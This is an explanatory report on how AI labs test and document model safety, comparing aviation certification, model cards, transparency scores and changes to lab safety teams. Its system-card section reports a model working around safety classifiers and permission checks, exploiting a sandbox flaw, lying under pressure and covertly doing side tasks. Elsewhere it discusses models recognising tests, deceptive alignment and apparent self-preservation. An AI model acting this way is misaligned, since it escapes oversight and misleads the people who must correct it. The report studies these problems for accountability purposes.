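The FAA requires aircraft designers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Designers add backup systems, keep them physically separate and give the crew warnings and procedures. If they can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure.

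For complex software, where nobody can test every possible state, the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance. The maker checks systematically for errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with stricter checks when the possible consequences are worse. Makers can also use the service record of similar equipment. The FAA has kept its numerical targets since Concorde because aircraft built under this combination of rules have been acceptably safe in service.

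These methods have critics too. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the aviation software standard of the time as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admit some people called this a caricature. In 2011 they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improved the chances of success. Aviation at least has a long service record by which to judge the result.

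In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI labs have adopted the vocabulary of this tradition without enough of its substance. They say aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A developer in another safety-critical industry could not declare a product safe just because tests of the finished version found no faults. Feakins and her colleagues want labs to record how they identified and reduced hazards from the start, including in their choice of training methods.

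Aircraft engineers can explain what each pump and valve is for and predict what happens when it breaks. AI developers only partly understand the inner workings of the models they train, so they depend more on testing, even though testing is weakest for the rare failures that matter most.

Backups are also harder to trust in software. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult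 for everyone.

The same problem arises with layered safeguards around an AI model. Suppose a model's trained refusals, a fast classifier and a slower reviewing model each stop 99% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets through. If the same unusual phrasing fools all three, as many as one in a hundred could get through. Labs can measure the combined failure rate by attacking the layers together, as the red-teamers did with Astra, but they can't calculate it by multiplying the separate rates.

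A good track record also provides limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, the chance that the next will not be safe is one in twelve. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Conventional engineers try to preserve that resemblance by changing as little as possible between designs, whereas frontier labs try to make each model substantially more capable than the last.

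### Four ways an AI test can mislead

**Weak elicitation** can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and testers may fall short because they write poor prompts, lack the right software tools or run out of time. Anthropic's biosecurity specialists could get past the model's refusals in 2023, whereas the UK AI Security Institute ran short of time with Astra in 2026. A report that a model failed a dangerous task means little unless it also describes how hard the testers tried.

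A safety test result can lose its relevance if the lab later changes the model. Labs often continue training a model after testing begins, and they can change its instructions and filters at any time. A similar problem arose in a public ranking of chatbots by popularity in April 2025, when Meta drew criticism for entering an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released.

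Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program less reliable, with no limit on how much, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. Under a strict application of this rule to AI, a lab would have to restart its count of failure-free trials whenever it retrained its model. That is too harsh for a small change, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much of the old evidence still applies. CSET recommends repeating red-teaming regularly.

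A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. This is a more serious problem for the rule of three than a small sample is. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, 10 million clean trials are no better than 10,000, because none of them resembles real use.

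The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Feakins and colleagues used it as one of two hazards in their worked example of a safety argument. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or read the model's chain of thought for signs that it has detected the test. Reading the chain of thought works only if it is legible and reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

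A benchmark saturates when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. A test of dangerous capabilities stops being reassuring much earlier, as soon as a model passes the level that was supposed to cause concern. Astra, for example, scored far above the warning line on OpenAI's virology test. The test could still show whether the next model was better, but OpenAI could no longer use it to argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous. To justify release, OpenAI would need harder tests or evidence about its safeguards.

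### What imperfect tests are good for

Defenders of current testing can accept all this and still reply that labs rarely need to prove a failure rate of one in a billion. Labs often need to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one or whether an update has broken something, which are much easier questions to answer.

In Irregular's tests, for example, Astra solved more than twice as many hacking challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the conclusion that Astra is better at hacking doesn't depend on how closely the challenges resemble a real attack.

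Tests are also good at catching regressions, which are faults that an update introduces or brings back. By the retry formula, if an update causes a model to fail 1% of the time, 300 independent prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A lab can run that many after every change. The same 300 prompts would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a million uses, but many regressions are much more common than that. A fault found in testing can also matter whatever its exact frequency. For example, test results led OpenAI to cancel a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

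Labs should keep running tests that prove little about a model's absolute safety, because the results can still be useful for comparing it with its predecessor. But this comparison assumes that the test's flaws affect both models equally. A newer model may be better at recognising tests, or its developers may have trained it on attacks very like the ones in the test. Either would make it look safer than its predecessor without being safer. Comparisons also require the same prompts, number of attempts and grader for both models, and outsiders can check this only when the lab publishes those details with the score.

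## Model cards and system cards: what they contain and what they leave out

Labs usually publish the details of their tests in a model card or a system card. Model cards were originally much shorter than they are today. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a record of one or two pages for any trained model that developers released.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" raises a concern about people who rely on a model, or are affected by it, without knowing where it fails. Researchers had found systematic bias in commercial programs for recognising faces and filtering toxic comments, but only after the programs were in use and people had complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made a disproportionate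 number of errors on darker-skinned women.

### The nine-part template

Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated their template on a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Part of the card | What the developer records | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and type of model | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; version 1, 2018; a neural network for images |
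| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Cartoon effects, help for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity, with results only for age and gender |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, with reasons for the choice | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
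| Evaluation data | Test datasets, with reasons for the choice | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail as for the test data, where possible | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only |
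| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users | No results for race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The most important part of a model card is the results. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report them separately for each group, because a single average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a face detector gets 2% of 900 younger faces wrong and 32% of 100 older ones, its overall error rate is only 5%.

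The real smile detector had a problem of this kind. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse set of users. They thought it would be most useful where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, such as in an app that picks fun moments from an album.

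"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups, and illustrates the need with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men in its factories, so separate figures for women and for Black people would not have revealed the problem.

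The paper's other example was a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by the fifth, the developers had largely evened out its performance. Mitchell and colleagues put both sets of results on the card to show how much a model can change, and recommended a new card for every release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" draws on practices in industries with more experience of testing. Electronics manufacturers publish datasheets that give a component's performance under various test conditions. In car safety, testers introduced crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug companies tested some medicines only on men, and women then received doses that were too high.

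Mitchell and colleagues also cited a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule that requires companies applying to sell a new drug to present its safety and effectiveness data by sex, age and race. The rule does not make companies enrol more people from any group, so a company could comply with results from a handful of older patients, which would be almost no use for ruling out a rare side effect. A model card's results for a group can also be based on too little data, which is why Mitchell and colleagues thought confidence intervals were especially important for these results.

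"Model Cards for Model Reporting" warns that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and says that cards are unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading ones. It also recommends outside audits and adversarial testing. It expects developers to publish a card after a careful review has found that the model's likely benefits outweigh its risks, so the card was never meant to determine whether a model should be released.

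### From two pages to more than two hundred

The model card template suits a model built for one task. A smile detector's developers can list the conditions that affect it, but chatbot users may ask for almost anything. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card of about 60 pages. In it, the company compared harmful answers from an early version with safer answers from the launch version, and discussed risks ranging from invented facts to weapons.

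In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Mitchell and colleagues had accepted that a company might have to keep its training data private, but they still wanted basic facts about the groups of people the data covered.

By 2025, labs were publishing very different documents under similar names. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation for five frontier models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole, including studies of the model's inner workings. xAI concentrated on Grok 4.1's refusals and resistance to attack. Meta included Llama 4's environmental footprint, and Google covered Gemini 3's training data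 and architecture as well as its safety.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how much system cards have grown. It is 212 pages long, including six for the cover and table of contents. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and is more permissive in those fields.

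| Section | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | 4 | Findings in each area |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, outside testers |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from a misaligned model |
| Cyber | 14 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws; safeguards against misuse |
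| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents; hostile instructions hidden in what the model reads |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Honesty, misbehaviour during use, ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare assessment | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, professional work, healthcare, languages |
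| Appendix | 7 | Welfare interview questions; websites blocked during one test |

Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

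In the agentic section, Anthropic tested whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. A version without the usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated. Readers who find this explanation too convenient can challenge it only because Anthropic published both the score and its reasons for discounting it.

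The long alignment section contains other unflattering results. In rare cases during internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. During an outside partner's test, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. It was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more likely to tell a lie it judged nearly harmless. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at carrying out side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

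The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, compares such a card to a brochure that the manufacturer chose to print. The comparison is unfair here because this card reports that the new model is less honest than the old one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed that the model, working as an agent without its production safeguards, had refused malicious requests less often than any of the models it was compared with.

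The criticism is fairer when applied to what Anthropic leaves out. The account of the data and process behind Fable 5.1 fills less than one of the card's 212 pages. It describes the data as a proprietary mixture of public internet content, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The card has no section on the model's size, the computing power that went into it or the energy it consumed. It also gives little space to separate results for different groups of people, the main idea of the 2019 template. The whole subsection on bias and integrity takes up seven pages, and the one on performance in different languages about two.

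The system card also omits much of the reasoning behind Anthropic's view that the risk from misaligned models is low. The full argument is in the company's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August with redactions and covers some models the company has not released. The card gives only the conclusion and what has changed in the argument.

### Length and comparability

Anthropic's card is long by current standards, though not by Anthropic's own. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the length of the June 2026 card for the previous model as 319 pages. Anthropic has since kept to the same layout. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card for the model that Anthropic launched on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The section numbers in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), match those of the September card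 up to at least the section on agentic safety.

In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards from several labs. The cards total about 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, is below that average at 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index from the same project.

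The cards are also hard to compare, which makes their length more of a problem. Campsie and colleagues found that some labs concentrate on capability benchmarks while others give more space to safety tests or to the reasons for release. Even when two labs report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions of it, different software tools or a different amount of reasoning time. The researchers eventually condensed the documents into Pokémon-style trading cards to see whether that made the models easier to compare.

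A long card gives specialists something to examine, where a short one would force them to trust the lab's summary. But a hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe to use with patients doesn't need 27 pages on model welfare. Mitchell and colleagues had buyers like this hospital in mind. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* observes that the modern documents must explain a release to regulators, journalists, researchers and the general public at once.

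Anthropic, like OpenAI, has revised cards after publishing them. Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a dated list of changes. Most were small, such as corrections to model names on charts. A more important one reflected a change to Anthropic's safeguards against using the model to develop other advanced AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the card, Anthropic rewrote the description to match and removed a footnote that no longer applied, but kept the account of the earlier safeguards where the welfare section needed it. Readers can follow these changes because Anthropic listed them, which labs have not always done when editing their safety frameworks.

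### How complete the cards are

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face to measure how complete they were. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models there had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

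The researchers also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, so good documentation may help a developer attract users. But most of the 32,111 cards described small models from small teams, so the results may not apply to frontier labs.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores large companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use. The AI Downside reports that ten developers averaged 37 in 2023 and that none earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its training data. In the December 2025 edition, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues reported that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers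 had changed some questions between editions, so part of the fall may be due to a harder test.

Mamirov and colleagues tried to make such scoring cheap. They began by reading 100 model cards on Hugging Face, which used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use a model. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture and test metrics. About 65% mentioned a safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% discussed how to interpret the model's inner workings.

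They then scored the public documentation for 50 models. For each topic, a program searched the web for evidence, and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. The process cost less than $3. Safety evaluations and critical risks together made up 45% of the total possible score.

The largest gaps were in tests for deceptive behaviour, invented facts and child safety. Each topic was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50 models. The models lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on invented facts and 116 (58%) on child safety.

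xAI was among the best performers on this scale, at about 80%, in the same month that the Stanford-led index gave it 14 out of 100. The two groups were measuring different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave much of the credit for publishing anything detailed about safety, whereas the index also asks about training data, computing power and what happens after release. A company's "transparency score" thus depends heavily on which questions the scorer asks. Neither method can establish whether a company's statements are true.

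Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, pose a separate problem because the developer can't supervise what other people do with them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They found that all but two had a card, and that 75.2% had safety-specific fields but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

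That last figure would rise to about 40% if it included Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba had published a usage policy for Qwen but did not mention it in the models' cards or licences. Chae and colleagues left Qwen out because a developer who downloads the model might never learn that the policy exists.

Safety content was measured largely by keyword search, which shows whether a card mentions a subject more easily than whether it covers the subject well. Many cards warned only in general terms that the model might produce harmful content, without describing any test or known failure. Developers seldom explained in a standard way which other models had shaped theirs, for example by generating training data. A model's popularity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many relevant keywords its documentation contained, so users evidently do not put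 enough pressure on developers to fill the gaps.

### Late and missing cards

A card can help people decide whether to use a model only if the lab publishes the card before they decide. Three cases in 2025 showed that a lab could easily publish a card late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would provide documentation when the model became generally available. The first card was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it gave few details of the safety tests. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments, but Google said it had kept them.

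Calling a release experimental warns users to expect faults, but it does little to reduce the risk of misuse once the public can use the model. Google had also promised public reporting in the 2023 White House commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since its o3 model, released two days later, was more capable and did have a card. But OpenAI used its own definition of a frontier model, and a less capable model can still give bad advice to many people. In May 2025, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

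xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Researchers at rival labs criticised the delay. xAI offered little public explanation, though its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, denied that it had failed to test for dangerous capabilities. Without a card, nobody outside could tell how thorough those tests had been.

xAI's documentation was still drawing comment in 2026. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August, as the first Grok model with any extensive model card. Mamirov and colleagues had already reviewed documentation for Grok 4.1, so the company had published something earlier. Whether a card exists is easy to verify, but people can disagree about whether it is good enough.

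### What the STREAM standard would fix

A lab can publish a long card on time but describe its tests too vaguely for anyone to judge them. Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard called STREAM to address this, starting with tests of chemical and biological capability. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society, and produced a three-page template for labs to fill in.

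STREAM asks a lab to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, and how people performed on the same questions. It also asks the lab to explain how the result affected its judgement of the risk.

On OpenAI's virology test, Astra scored far above both the human experts' average and the warning line. To judge whether that score is alarming or unremarkable, a reader needs to know who the experts were, how long they had and whether they could look things up. The reader also needs to know how many attempts Astra had, whether its safeguards were on and how OpenAI counted refusals.

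*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* makes a similar case about other kinds of risk. Its main example is OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's persuasiveness. The results for text and speech differed, but OpenAI gave persuasion a single overall rating of medium. The article argues that readers should be able to see which version the lab tested, what it compared the model with, what rule determined the threshold, which safeguards were active and how much uncertainty remained.

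STREAM would make weak elicitation easier to spot and help readers compare labs. It can't fix a poor test, since a lab could describe an irrelevant one in full detail. Labs also have a legitimate reason to keep the questions in a weapons test private. Most importantly, STREAM is voluntary, and it wouldn't reveal tests that a lab chose not to mention.

### Who answers for an omission

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that although the company's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He therefore proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators access much like that of its employees. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) drew attention to this reason for the proposal.

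A US drug company has much less choice about its label. The company drafts the text, but the FDA must approve it and can check it against the trial data. Regulations set the headings and their order. The headings include approved uses, dosage, reasons not to take the drug, warnings, side effects and use in particular groups such as older patients. For the most serious risks, the FDA can require a boxed warning near the top.

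After approval, the company must still update the label when it learns of a new hazard, and it can often strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Diana Levine, a musician who lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The manufacturer argued that it could not be liable under state law for a label that the FDA had approved. The court disagreed and held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label's content at all times.

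Electronics datasheets are a closer match for model cards, because the manufacturer writes them and a regulator usually doesn't approve the text. Custom determines most of their contents, such as minimum, typical and maximum values, the test conditions behind them, and the limits beyond which the part may be damaged. Engineers can measure the component themselves, and if it fails to meet its specification, the buyer may have a claim under the contract of sale.

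Buyers of AI models can repeat some published tests if the lab used public test data, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended. They usually can't test the version without safeguards or rerun a lab's private evaluations, so the results that matter most for severe risks are among the hardest to check.

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports discuss dangers to the public at length. Chakravorti (2026) overlooks them in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, which criticizes the company for writing so much about the dangers to shareholders and little about those to everyone else. But investors are better protected against omissions than users are. US securities law lets investors sue when a company leaves an important fact out of the document it uses to sell shares, and members of the public have no comparable general right over a system card. Anthropic says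 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that California and New York law already require frontier developers to publish system cards. That is a lighter duty than having to get a regulator to approve them.

Labs could make omissions easier to see, without waiting for a regulator, by agreeing on a fixed list of headings. A lab that had not run a test, or did not want to publish the result, would then have to leave a visible gap. The smile detector's 2019 card made such an omission visible by listing the lack of results for race or skin type under its caveats.

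## Safety teams: their work, resources and turnover

A lab's safety teams run most of the tests reported in a system card and build the safeguards it describes. A large lab has several such teams, and their work differs so much that news of a "safety team" closing is hard to interpret without knowing which team closed.

### What the teams do before a launch

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team does alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.) The team used to favour ideas that might apply to far more advanced systems, but Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that it now works closely with the people who train Gemini. For Gemini 3 Pro, it assessed how well the model could act stealthily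 and how readable its chain of thought was, and Google used the results in its risk report. The team also investigates odd behaviour. When one model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, the researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions.

Capability evaluators measure how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do. Before a launch, evaluators give the lab scores to compare with its capability thresholds, and they judge the borderline scores.

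Other staff work on misuse and product safety. Google DeepMind has a Mitigations group that trains models to refuse harmful requests, hardens them against jailbreaks and bans abusive accounts, according to Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, part of an online guide to AI safety research. Google also wanted to detect misuse with probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, but installing them meant changing many parts of the software that runs Gemini. Shah and Farquhar credit the company's safety framework with getting such lengthy work started well before Google needed it.

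Security teams protect model weights and keep models being tested off the open internet. Google's security staff also worked with Shah and Farquhar's team on software that monitors the AI agents Google uses internally. Since the Hugging Face breach, security work has been hard to separate from alignment work, because a model can now break into systems itself.

Policy and ethics teams study a model's effects on people and help decide which uses to allow. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team researches how people use AI. Google has a responsibility team of about 90 people that studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. It also tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, work that capability evaluators would do at another lab.

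### Google's ethics team and the founding of Anthropic

A research paper led to an early public break between an AI company and its internal critics. Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had proposed the model card. In 2020 they and others wrote a paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused them.

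In December 2020 Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, a prominent critic of its treatment of Gebru, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company.

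OpenAI's first large loss of safety staff was more amicable, at least in public. In December 2020 the company announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. They planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, which they founded as Anthropic in 2021. His co-founders included his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and the researchers Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI had lost some of its most experienced safety staff to a competitor that soon had its own products.

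### OpenAI's teams since 2023

OpenAI has created and closed safety teams more often than its main rivals, or at least more visibly.

| Team | Created | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Find ways to control AI far more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders left |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them | OpenAI split its work among several leaders in July 2026, but denies disbanding it |
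| AGI Readiness | Before 2024 | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024 when its leader left |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone | Disbanded by February 2026; seven employees moved to other teams |

Superalignment had the most ambitious goal. Its co-leader Jan Leike said on the AXRP podcast (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023) that the team wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the effort computing power equal to "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promised amount was fixed, so it would be only 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold.

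OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised it, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). In May 2024 the team's leaders, Jan Leike and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported this criticism and his call for cultural change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed the company had a lot more to do.

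Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left that October. He wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He also wanted more freedom to publish. The economists on his team moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the others went (Fortune, 2024). Altman had earlier rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). Like Gebru's dispute with Google, these cases concerned what people inside a company may publish about its risks.

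OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders repeatedly. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. The company said at the time that it had consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that later reviewed Astra. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led Preparedness for about five months.

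The largest reorganisation came in July 2026. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

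Several others left at about the same time, including Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, followed after less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes this division of the work. The disagreement is over whether several leaders with separate subjects still amount to one team.

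### Meta, Google, Anthropic and xAI today

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of its members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to work on AI infrastructure. Meta said both groups would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

In 2024 Google transferred the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* explains that this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team to global affairs, the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports concern inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Some staff also told managers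 that they would see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

The two Google groups may not contain the same people, but Google's reason for the first move is a good argument against the second. If evaluators work better when they sit near the people building models, moving them to the lobbying organisation should make their work harder. Shah and Farquhar's alignment team, a separate group, described itself in July as DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk.

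In March 2026 Anthropic brought its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams together in the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic says the institute exists to tell the world what the company is learning about powerful AI. As at Google, some of the people who test for dangerous capabilities therefore belong to a unit that deals with the public. Unlike Google, Anthropic kept that unit separate from its Public Policy organisation, which has its own head. Anthropic's alignment researchers and the staff who build its safeguards against misuse work outside the institute.

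xAI, now part of SpaceX, reveals much less about how it organises safety work. Its 2025 risk framework said that the company intended to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but did not describe a team behind them. In January 2026 CNN reported that three people had recently left what was already a small safety team.

### How many people, and how much computing power

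None of these labs regularly publishes the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety. The available numbers come from journalists, former employees and occasional announcements, and they measure different things.

| Group | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 30, falling to about 16 | Early 2024 to August 2024 |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | 7 | Early 2026 |
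| Anthropic Institute | About 30 | March 2026 |
| Google's responsibility team | About 90 | August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team | No public figure in its 2026 update | July 2026 |
| xAI's safety staff | No figure; CNN described the team as small | January 2026 |

The first row comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 and spoke to Fortune (2024). He did not think the departures were coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". His count leaves out staff working on misuse of OpenAI's current products, so it does not show that the company had only 16 people working on safety.

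His figures still give some sense of scale. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, so 30 people would have been roughly 4% of its staff. After the departures, the share was probably below 2%, because the company had kept hiring.

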